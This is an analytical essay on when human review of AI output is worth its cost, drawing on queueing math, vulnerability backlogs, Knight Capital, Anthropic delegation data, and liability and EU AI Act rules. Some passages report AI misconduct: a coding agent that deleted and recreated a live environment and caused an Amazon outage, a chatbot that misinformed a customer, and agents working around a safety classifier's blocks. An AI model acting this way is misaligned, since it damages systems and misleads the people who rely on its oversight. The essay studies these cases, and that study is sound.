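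The gap has grown since then. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws by 2 November, up from 5,008 on 26 August. At that rate, about 20 a day, they would need more than four years to check the rest, even if Anthropic's models found no more. The models had added nearly 12,000 candidates since September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

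Maintainers still have to fix a flaw after it has been confirmed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck, a security firm, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger of flaws in open-source software. EconoTimes puts the number of flaws marked as disclosed at 5,087, so maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about. Earlier in the year, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

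VulnCheck's account is harsher than the data justify. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism was right and some rested on a misreading. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. eWeek adds that some fixes never get a public notice. A maintainer who leaves a flaw open for a month may also be writing and testing the fix, not just reviewing.

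Even so, the case shows how much depends on who does the first check. Reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they examined, which suggests that the models' findings are mostly real. But VulnCheck reports that when Anthropic offered a scanning service that left more of the checking to maintainers, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. They may define a security flaw more strictly than Anthropic's reviewers do. Volunteers still spent time on the rejected reports, and Anthropic's accounts don't include that time.

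### When a computer can do the checking

Mathematics takes less human effort to review than any other difficult work. In a *formal proof*, every step is written in a language that a program called a proof checker can verify. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher produced it in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions mean this, but doesn't have to read the proof.

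The checker also rejects failed attempts, so people spend no time reviewing them. In the GDPval formula, a person reviews every attempt, and the expected time with repeated tries is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. If a computer rejected every failure, the person would review only the attempt that passed, and the expected time would fall to *M*/*w* + *R*. For GPT-5, that is about 121 minutes instead of 291. If the person could then trust the check and spend ten minutes on the final review instead of 109, the job would take under 22 minutes, about 19 times as fast as working without AI.

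So the agents could work for 11 days without anyone judging the pieces. They did a bounded task in a very long chain, with one review at the end that took little effort, an arrangement that would be optimal under Demirer and colleagues' model. Few companies have work like this. For an analysis of cancellations, a computer could check that the customers in the report add up to the number in the billing system, but nobody can write down formally what makes the analysis useful.

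Automated tests for software are the nearest equivalent in everyday use, but they can pass bad work and fail good work. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed. OpenAI examined programming benchmarks and found that tests can also be too strict. Programmers often write tests for one particular solution, which then fail other solutions that work equally well. Tests do screen out bad work with little effort. METR's maintainers looked at some changes that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of those issues.

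### AI systems as reviewers

Where no test exists, a company can use another AI system to review the work. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. It found that AI agents' involvement was associated with faster decisions in two of the three adoption patterns it identified, but found no matching improvement in review quality.

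People also seem to act less often on comments from AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that discussions in which people review human-written code lead to related changes more often than discussions involving AI agents. Comments that nobody acts on still take time to read, so an AI reviewer that raises many small points can add to people's work rather than reduce it.

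*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that maintainers merged 45 per cent of pull requests on which only AI reviewers had commented, and 68 per cent of those on which only people had. The paper concludes that human involvement substantially improves the outcome. It may, but the gap could also arise because people choose what to review. If maintainers ignore pull requests they don't want, those will have only AI comments and will mostly go unmerged, however good the comments are.

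AI judges come closer to people on office work than these results might suggest. OpenAI trained a model to grade GDPval deliverables, and it agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still don't treat the model as a full substitute for expert graders. An AI grader could also agree with experts on most deliverables but miss the rare catastrophic one, and catching those is the main reason to pay for a review.

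It is safer to have an AI reviewer check changes before a person does. Suppose 30 of every 100 changes are bad, and the AI reviewer rejects 70 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. The person then has 72 changes to read instead of 100, and only nine of them are bad. This saves more than a quarter of the human reviewing, but the AI system has to redo seven good changes. If the company dropped human review, it would save the rest of that time too, but one in eight of the changes it accepted would be bad.

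This arrangement also makes the person's job harder. The nine bad changes are the ones the first reviewer missed, and the person sees so few that it is tempting to stop looking for them. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same things, the person will catch a smaller share of these bad changes than they would in unscreened work.

### Judging which research is worth doing

AI reviewers do worst where even experts find it hard to agree. *TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Each model judged which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs, and the researchers compared its choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would match them 77 per cent of the time.

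Guessing would score 50 per cent on average, and with only 92 pairs, a guesser would usually score between 40 and 60. So even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. These models are far better than their predecessors at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training. Research proposals can't be checked that way, because nobody knows for months or years whether a project was worth doing.

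A company could try to make up for weak judges by using many of them. If each judge were right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote among 13 would be right 77 per cent of the time, as often as one expert. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 13 copies would improve much less on a single copy. Three experts who erred independently would be right about 87 per cent of the time by majority vote, but the company would have to pay all three to read every proposal.

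## When waiting for a person costs more than the check is worth

An expert who needs ten minutes to judge a proposal may not open it until the next morning. The company pays for ten minutes of work, but whoever needs the answer waits overnight. Making outputs easier to judge shortens the review, but the wait depends more on how busy the reviewers are. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the work loses value.

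Suppose a job has ten steps that each take an AI system six minutes, and every checkpoint takes two hours, including both the wait for a person and the review itself.

| | Ten checkpoints | One final review |
|---|---|---|
| AI at its present speed | 21 h | 3 h |
| AI ten times as fast | 20.1 h | 2.1 h |

The faster system saves 54 minutes in both columns. That is 30 per cent of the job with one review but only 4 per cent with ten, because the checkpoints then take up most of the time.

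### Why busy reviewers cause long waits

The two-hour wait is an assumption, and a small change in workload can alter it a great deal. For a queue with one reviewer, the standard formula is

average wait = review time × load / (1 − load),

where load is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. The formula assumes that work arrives at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. At 80 per cent load, the average wait is four times the length of a review, and at 95 per cent it is 19 times. If a review takes 15 minutes, the wait rises from one hour to four and three-quarter hours, although the reviewer has only 19 per cent more work. At 100 per cent the queue grows without limit.

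AI can therefore cause long delays without making any single review harder. By the same formula, if the reviewer at 95 per cent load could do each review in half the time, the average wait would fall from almost five hours to about seven minutes. Hiring a second reviewer to share the queue instead would cut the wait to about four minutes, but the company would then be paying two people who each have nothing to review more than half the time.

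An AI system's outputs can wait for review even when the reviewer has no backlog. If the system works around the clock and its reviewer works 40 hours a week, about three-quarters of the outputs arrive while the reviewer is away.

### How long code changes wait

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. At the 75th percentile, changes written by AI agents waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer, compared with 201 minutes for other changes. A quarter of the changes in each group waited longer.

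| Who wrote the change | Minutes before review began | Minutes in review | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 1,055 | 382 | 293 |
| Person with AI help | 496 | 194 | 408 |
| Person without AI | 201 | 252 | 157 |

Agents' changes waited more than five times as long as people's for a review to begin, but the reviews took only about one and a half times as long. LinearB suggests that reviewers put off large changes that nobody can explain, and that agents' changes often have no owner pushing to merge them. Companies also give agents a lot of low-priority work. Teams merged only 32.7 per cent of AI changes within 30 days, compared with 84.4 per cent of people's, so some of the waiting probably did no harm.

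LinearB sells software for speeding up reviews, and its monthly data on AI tools stops in September 2025. The companion page, *Engineering benchmarks and research*, describes all the AI findings as correlations.

In public projects, by contrast, agent-written changes are merged faster than people's. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the median agent-written change took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for people's changes rose from about five hours to eight. One likely reason is that the developer who launched the agent often reviews its work alone and is already at the keyboard, so there is hardly any queue. In the average project, that developer was the only person to examine 40 per cent of the agent's merged changes. The merge times also leave out changes that maintainers never merged, which may include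 many of those that waited longest.

An overall median wait combines changes that go straight through with changes that stop for a check. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 58 per cent of merged agent changes were merged within six minutes of being opened, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' changes took to resolve, after allowing for the size of the change and which agent wrote it. In a project one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long for agents' changes and 2.2 times as long for people's. So the delay depends a good deal on how each project organises its reviewing, which a company can change.

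Projects also seem to wait longer when mistakes could do more harm. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), agents' security-related changes spent a median of 3.9 hours in review, compared with about seven minutes for their other changes. Reviewers also discussed the security changes more, so the extra time wasn't all idle waiting.

### A rule for deciding whether to wait

A check is worth making when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the review plus the value lost by waiting. In symbols, this is

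*p* × *c* × *L* > *R* + *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss if a wrong one gets through, *R* is the cost of the review and *D* is the value lost by waiting. If an opportunity worth *V* loses half its value every *h* hours, a wait of *w* hours costs

*D* = *V* × (1 − 0.5^(*w*/*h*)).

Suppose a competitor raises its prices, and the subscription company's AI system drafts an offer to the competitor's customers. The offer is worth $10,000 if it goes out immediately. It has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, such as a price below cost, and a reviewer would catch 80 per cent of these mistakes. If a mistake costs $50,000, the check prevents an expected loss of $2,000. If the company can withdraw a mistaken offer and limit the damage to $5,000, the check prevents an expected loss of only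 $200. The check costs $100, and its result arrives after two hours.

| Offer loses half its value in | Cost of review and waiting | Worth checking if a mistake costs $50,000? | Worth checking if a mistake costs $5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $119 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 day | $661 | Yes | No |
| 4 hours | $3,029 | No | No |
| 1 hour | $7,600 | No | No |

For the $50,000 mistake, the two-hour check is worthwhile only if the offer takes at least about six and a half hours to lose half its value. If the reviewer could respond in 15 minutes, that minimum would fall to about 50 minutes. For the mistake that the company can mostly undo, the minimum for the two-hour check is nearly six days.

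The rule compares checking with not checking, but a company can also decline to act, so urgency alone is a poor reason to skip a check on something nobody can undo. If a mistake would cost $500,000, for example, sending the offer unchecked would carry an expected loss of $25,000, far more than the offer is worth. The company should then wait for the reviewer if the offer loses half its value in four hours, and not send it at all if it loses half in one hour.

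### Trades that no person has time to approve

High-frequency trading is the hardest case for human approval because firms' computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a price difference loses half its value every millisecond, it will have halved a thousand times by the time a trader takes one second to approve an order. Gwern, who uses trading to illustrate Amdahl's law, concludes that a firm can't put many people in this loop, and adds that having so few people makes it hard to find a fault and intervene before the losses mount.

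Peter McCluskey, the blogger who imagined the pizza company, replies on Bayesian Investor that people can take part earlier. A trading firm could do all the learning and make all the strategic decisions before it switches its system on, when people and AI have time to work together. While trading, the system would only react to patterns in numbers, and a separate process would improve it later. McCluskey expects this to earn about as much as telling an AI system to maximise long-run returns. He wouldn't want a human-level system choosing its own way to make money, because it might not distinguish a strategy that fails gracefully from one that fails catastrophically.

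This is a good answer to the claim that speed requires broad goals. McCluskey is less sure how long it will hold outside trading, because people might make so many mistakes guiding AI systems that companies replace those people, as happened in chess. The answer also depends on the firm correctly installing what people approved, which Knight Capital failed to do.

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes its failure. The document is a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. In late July 2012 a technician installed new trading code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched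 it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the old function's check for completed orders and hadn't retested the function afterwards.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior employees saw an unusual position building up at the opening. Then, while trying to fix the fault with the system still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to produce the same error.

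Under the decision rule, a human check was worth the wait at some points in this story but not at others. Having a person approve each order would have destroyed the business. A second technician could have checked the installation in perhaps an hour, with days to spare before the launch. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of this kind could have averted the loss, but Knight had no written procedure requiring one.

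### Limits that a computer enforces

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At their average rate of growth, these would have passed $2 million in about one second, so only a computer could have enforced the limit in time.

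US rules already required automatic controls. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and orders that look like duplicates. People review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive certifies them. People still decide how much the firm may risk, while the automatic check on each order takes almost no time.

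Such limits work only against dangers that somebody thought to measure. Knight had a control on prices, but it allowed orders up to 9.5 per cent away from the best market price and didn't cover orders like the 212 that started the trouble. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists other failings it has found in its guidance, *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set limits too loosely for their business or exclude certain types of order. Others raise a limit during the day without making sure it goes back down.

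The subscription company could copy the arrangement by capping each discount and the monthly total. Without the monthly cap, thousands of small discounts could add up to a large loss. But neither cap would stop the system from sending an offer to a customer who has just died.

### Keeping people involved without stopping the work

Running jobs side by side keeps the AI system busy but doesn't bring any one answer sooner, and it can lengthen the wait. If each of a job's ten reviews takes six minutes, the job needs an hour of reviewing. A reviewer who receives nearly one job an hour will be close to full load, where queues grow fastest.

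The AI system can also keep working on the same job while a person reviews the earlier steps. If the person finds a mistake, the system discards everything after it and starts again from there. In the ten-step example, if each step has a 95 per cent chance of success and reviewers catch every mistake, the average times are as follows.

| Arrangement | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Stop for review after every step | 22.1 h |
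| Review once at the end | 5 h |
| Review every step while work continues | 4.1 h |

The last arrangement is the fastest because a person can reject a bad step before the final review, and the system then redoes only part of the job. It still needs about ten reviews, so it saves waiting time but not the reviewer's time. It works only while the company can throw the results away, so the system has to stop for review before it does something that can't be undone, such as emailing a report to investors.

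If the company can reverse an action, people can review it afterwards. The damage depends on how fast the system acts and how soon someone looks. Suppose it sends 50 offers an hour and each mistaken offer costs $20 to put right. A fault that makes every offer wrong costs $1,000 if it lasts an hour and $24,000 if it lasts a full day until the next review. The reviewer also needs a reliable way to stop the system. Knight's staff saw the problem at the opening but had no clear guidance on when to disconnect from the market.

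Reviewing only the exceptions reduces the work and the waiting. FINRA describes "soft" blocks, which hold an order until an employee decides whether to release it. It recommends that employees record their reasons and that a supervisor check them separately. As in Garicano's model, reviewing only the exceptions depends on the system flagging the right cases.

Exceptions also tend to arrive together, because whatever causes one is likely to cause more. Suppose the system flags five actions an hour and each takes a person six minutes. The person is busy half the time, and a flagged action waits six minutes on average. If the rate rises to nine and a half an hour, the average wait becomes almost two hours. An arrangement that works on an ordinary day may therefore fail during an emergency, when people are also under the most pressure to release everything in the queue.

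### Why delay favours standing goals

As the chain model showed, a company can cut its review costs by judging only the final output. This doesn't solve the problem of delay, because the final review also takes time, and combining decisions into a larger deliverable delays some of them.

Suppose the subscription company's website goes down at three in the morning, and each minute of downtime costs $200. An AI system finds a likely fix in two minutes. If it writes a recommendation and waits two hours for an engineer, the wait costs $24,000. Collecting a week's faults into one report would save the engineer's time but leave the site down all week. To avoid the delay, the company has to let the system act before anyone reviews its work. Because faults can happen at any hour, that permission has to last, which gives the system a standing goal of keeping the website running.

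The argument applies only to decisions that lose value quickly. A decision about changing suppliers can wait until morning, and a two-hour delay to an annual report on cancellations does almost no harm. Even for urgent work, the permission can be narrow. The company could let the system restart servers and undo recent changes, but still require an engineer's approval to delete data. Delay is therefore a strong reason to give AI systems standing goals for urgent, reversible work, but only a weak reason to hand over a company's strategy.

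But how fast an opportunity fades depends partly on competitors. If the company's rivals start answering price changes within minutes, an offer that used to take a day to lose half its value might take only four hours. In the earlier example, the check on a $50,000 mistake would then no longer be worth the wait, even though the company's AI system and reviewer were as good as before. Rules that apply to every competitor can limit this pressure. US brokers all have to run pre-trade checks, so none can lawfully get ahead by skipping them.

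## How much firms delegate in practice, and who bears the losses

Many programmers have stopped approving their AI systems' actions one at a time. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest come from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of other companies use to access its models. There the researchers could see only separate *tool calls*, single actions such as running a command or sending a message. To protect users' privacy, Claude itself read and classified the records.

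### From approving to watching

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can turn on automatic approval for all actions, and they do this more as they gain experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work, but now do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action can object in advance and rarely needs to interrupt. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions within a few months probably worked differently from the start.

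The number of interruptions also doesn't measure how many mistakes users catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions reduce the need for constant watching if Claude asks them at the right moments, but Anthropic doesn't claim to have established that it does.

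The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so most use is nothing like handing over a week of work. The longest turns have changed more than the median, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back a little. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that it depended on users' trust and the tasks they chose as well as on the models' abilities.

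Anthropic thinks its models could handle more independence than people give them. When its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But these staff know the system unusually well, so other companies may have good reason to delegate less.

On the public API, human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. They count any sign of involvement, not reviews, and leave out reviews that customers do later in their own software.

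Of the nearly one million tool calls in the sample, 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. At the same rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would take eight such actions a day.

### Whole goals are harder to see

Anthropic couldn't link separate API calls into longer jobs, so its data can't show how many companies have handed over whole goals. Some of the most independent uses, such as checking whether computer systems were healthy, watching email for urgent messages and trading cryptocurrency for profit, do look like standing goals, because none of them ends with an output for someone to judge. Claude rated the risk of the first two below 2 on a ten-point scale and the trading at 2.2, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

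A newer study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that in sessions up to April 2026, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished. They made only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work. Each request set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

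People who knew the subject delegated more at a time. An expert's request typically set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Experts and people with intermediate knowledge also reached a verified success, such as passing tests, about twice as often as novices. The people who got the most from each request were also those who could most easily have judged the work, so companies that hope to save money by having less skilled people supervise AI may get less from each request.

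The share of sessions spent on operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14 to 21 per cent in seven months. This work is closer to a standing goal than writing code is, but a person took part in every session counted. Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. An AI system with a standing goal would do most of its work in those sessions, so a shift towards delegating whole goals could be well under way without appearing in these figures.

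### Removing people and bringing them back

Usage data also don't show why a company drops a check or what happens afterwards. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, has described replacing many human approvals with an automatic check. Commands that are on an approved list or run in an isolated environment skip this check. A classifier examines the rest, blocks about 4 per cent of them and returns the reason to the agent, which can often find a safer way. Only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. That saves a lot of human attention, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions the classifier allows.

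In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments for new features, which staff had previously carried out. Product teams would usually get an immediate decision after filling in a questionnaire. Meta said that people would still handle new and complex issues. The company saves time straight away, but any privacy problem that the system misses may take years to emerge.

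In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025, after the company had cut back on people, its chief executive told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person. It kept the assistant and hired people to serve customers rather than to approve the assistant's answers.

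Amazon's cloud business added a checkpoint after an outage. In December 2025, a service that customers use to track their spending was down for about 13 hours in one region. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that an AI coding agent had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than AI, but said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, the step that could do the most damage. It didn't restrict its programmers' other uses of AI.

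These cases are too few to show whether removing or restoring people is more common. Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a check, and failures get more attention than successes. Klarna and Amazon could also see the harm quickly, through unhappy customers and a service that had stopped working, and this may have mattered. A company has less reason to bring people back if the harm is slow to appear or falls on someone else.

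### When skipping the check suits the worker

Even where a company requires checks, the worker often decides how carefully to do them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model this decision in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026). A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker wants the task to succeed but also to save effort. The institution has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

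In the paper's default example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI system 65 per cent. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs 6, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The institution also counts 30 per cent of the worker's effort as its own cost. Suppose the worker is so poor at spotting AI mistakes that checking isn't worth the trouble. Working by hand is then worth

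0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − effort = 4.5 − effort

to the worker, while delegating without a check is worth

0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1.

The worker will therefore delegate once doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort.

| Effort by hand | Worth to worker by hand | Worth to worker if delegated | Worker's choice | Worth to institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 3.15 | 3.10 | By hand | 7.1 |
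| 1.45 | 3.05 | 3.10 | Delegate, no check | 4.9 |

A worker who is very slightly less efficient switches completely, gaining 0.05 while the institution loses nearly a third of the task's value. This happens without anyone misjudging the AI system or being lazy by their own standards.

The paper's formulas give a gradual change from checked to unchecked delegation, although its text describes sharp transitions between all the ways of working in the model. If the task takes 2.5 units of effort by hand, the worker always delegates, and the amount of checking depends on *α*, which measures how easily the worker finds AI mistakes.

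| *α* | AI mistakes caught | Chance of success | Worth to institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 65% | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 66% | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 76% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 58% | 80% | 8.5 |

Work by hand would be worth about 6.8 to the institution, so delegation helps it only when *α* is above about 0.37. Workers with *α* between 0.18 and 0.37 do check the AI's work, and would truthfully say so if a manager asked, but they don't check enough for delegation to help the institution.

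Better AI can also make the institution worse off. With the original AI system, a worker who needs one unit of effort to do the task by hand and has an *α* of 0.1 does it by hand, which is worth 7.2 to the institution. If the system's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent, the worker delegates without checking, and the task's value to the institution falls to 6.2. In Demirer and colleagues' chain model, an upgrade can also lead a firm to drop several reviews at once, but the firm does so to reduce its own costs, whereas this worker delegates at the firm's expense.

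These results come from a model, and the paper only illustrates how to fit it to data. One clinician correctly diagnosed 17 of 38 cases alone and 15 with AI, taking about a third less time with AI. The difference of two cases could easily be chance. The AI system alone was right in 14 cases. The model is compatible with the gradual rise in automatic approval at Anthropic, because workers with different abilities would switch at different times.

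An institution can give workers a larger stake in the outcome. In the first example, the worker in the second row would return to working by hand if their loss from failure rose from 6 to just above 6.5. Huang and colleagues also find that rewarding checking directly leads more workers to check, if the institution can observe the checking. A recorded approval isn't enough to show that a worker checked.

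### Liability for harm to other people

A company has the same kind of conflict with its customers as the worker has with the company. When it drops a review, it keeps the time saved, while customers bear some of the resulting losses. Catalini and colleagues describe this social cost. Liability law can make the company bear those losses instead.

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800, including interest and fees.

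The case shows that a company can't easily shift blame to its software, but companies won't bring back human review because of awards this small. If one chatbot answer in 10,000 led to an $800 payment, preventing all such mistakes would save a company only eight cents per answer, which is too little to pay a person to check each one. The company would do better to have the chatbot link to the official policy.

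Expected liability also depends on how often injured people sue and win. In the earlier example of a discount campaign, a $4,000 review prevented $10,000 of harm, so the company would pay for the review only if it expected to bear more than 40 per cent of the harm. If the law made the company fully responsible but only one victim in ten recovered anything, it would expect to bear 10 per cent. The EU's updated Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* notes that most claimants would struggle to prove that the software caused their harm.

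US lawmakers have made several proposals to shift more of the losses to AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

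Making developers liable doesn't necessarily give their customers a reason to review AI work. Suppose the subscription company would bear 20 per cent of the harm from its discount campaign and the developer of its AI system would bear the other 80 per cent. Victims would get full compensation, but the company would still save $2,000 by skipping the review. The developer, facing an expected bill of $8,000, could offer the company a $2,500 discount for carrying out the review, which would leave both better off. But the developer would need some way to confirm that the company's staff had reviewed the campaign, and arranging that for thousands of customers could cost more than it saved.

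Dividing responsibility according to what each company did gives a more direct incentive to review. If a court assigned half of the $10,000 to the subscription company for skipping the review, the company would expect to pay $5,000 and would rather spend the $4,000 on the review. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has drafted a model state law under which developers, distributors and companies that use AI could share liability in this way. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators also want liability to cover both the makers and the users of advanced AI.

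Under the model law, courts deciding whether an AI model was defective would consider whether it had mechanisms for human control. This rewards companies for having people in place, but it could do so even if the reviewer signs everything. A second model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) avoids this problem for catastrophic harm by making frontier developers liable without proof of negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. A reviewer would then help the developer only by preventing harm, and an automatic safeguard that prevented more harm would be worth more to the developer. However, this second law would not cover discount campaigns or most other office work.

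### Legal duties to keep people in charge

Some laws require oversight before any harm occurs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Companies that use such a system must have it overseen by people with the necessary training and authority.

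The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk systems, a company could comply with monitoring like that of experienced Claude Code users, as long as its staff have real as well as formal authority. The subscription company's discount system would probably fall outside the high-risk list.

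The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies planning their oversight can no longer rely on the original timetable.

Fines can make oversight worth paying for even when it prevents little harm to the company itself. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. If overseeing a hiring system costs a large company €100,000 a year, avoiding a 1 per cent annual chance of a €15 million fine is worth more than that, at an average of €150,000 a year. Competitors in the EU have the same duty, just as competing brokers in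 the US are bound by the same rules.

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, which it expects would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells AI agents and would benefit from lighter rules. Its data show that experienced users prefer watching to approving, but they don't measure which catches more mistakes. The argument is most convincing for low-risk, reversible actions, which are far too numerous for anyone to examine carefully. It is much weaker for the 0.8 per cent of actions that nobody can undo, because a rule could require approval for only those without interrupting the rest of the work.

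The SAFE AI Act would apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. It would let a centre in the US Commerce Department require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, companies would face civil penalties for violations and states could set stricter rules.

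The bill is still a draft and has one Republican backer. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the government could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would not start until 18 months later, in mid-2028. Developers that had handed much of their research to AI systems by then would have to find people who could still follow the work well enough to oversee it.
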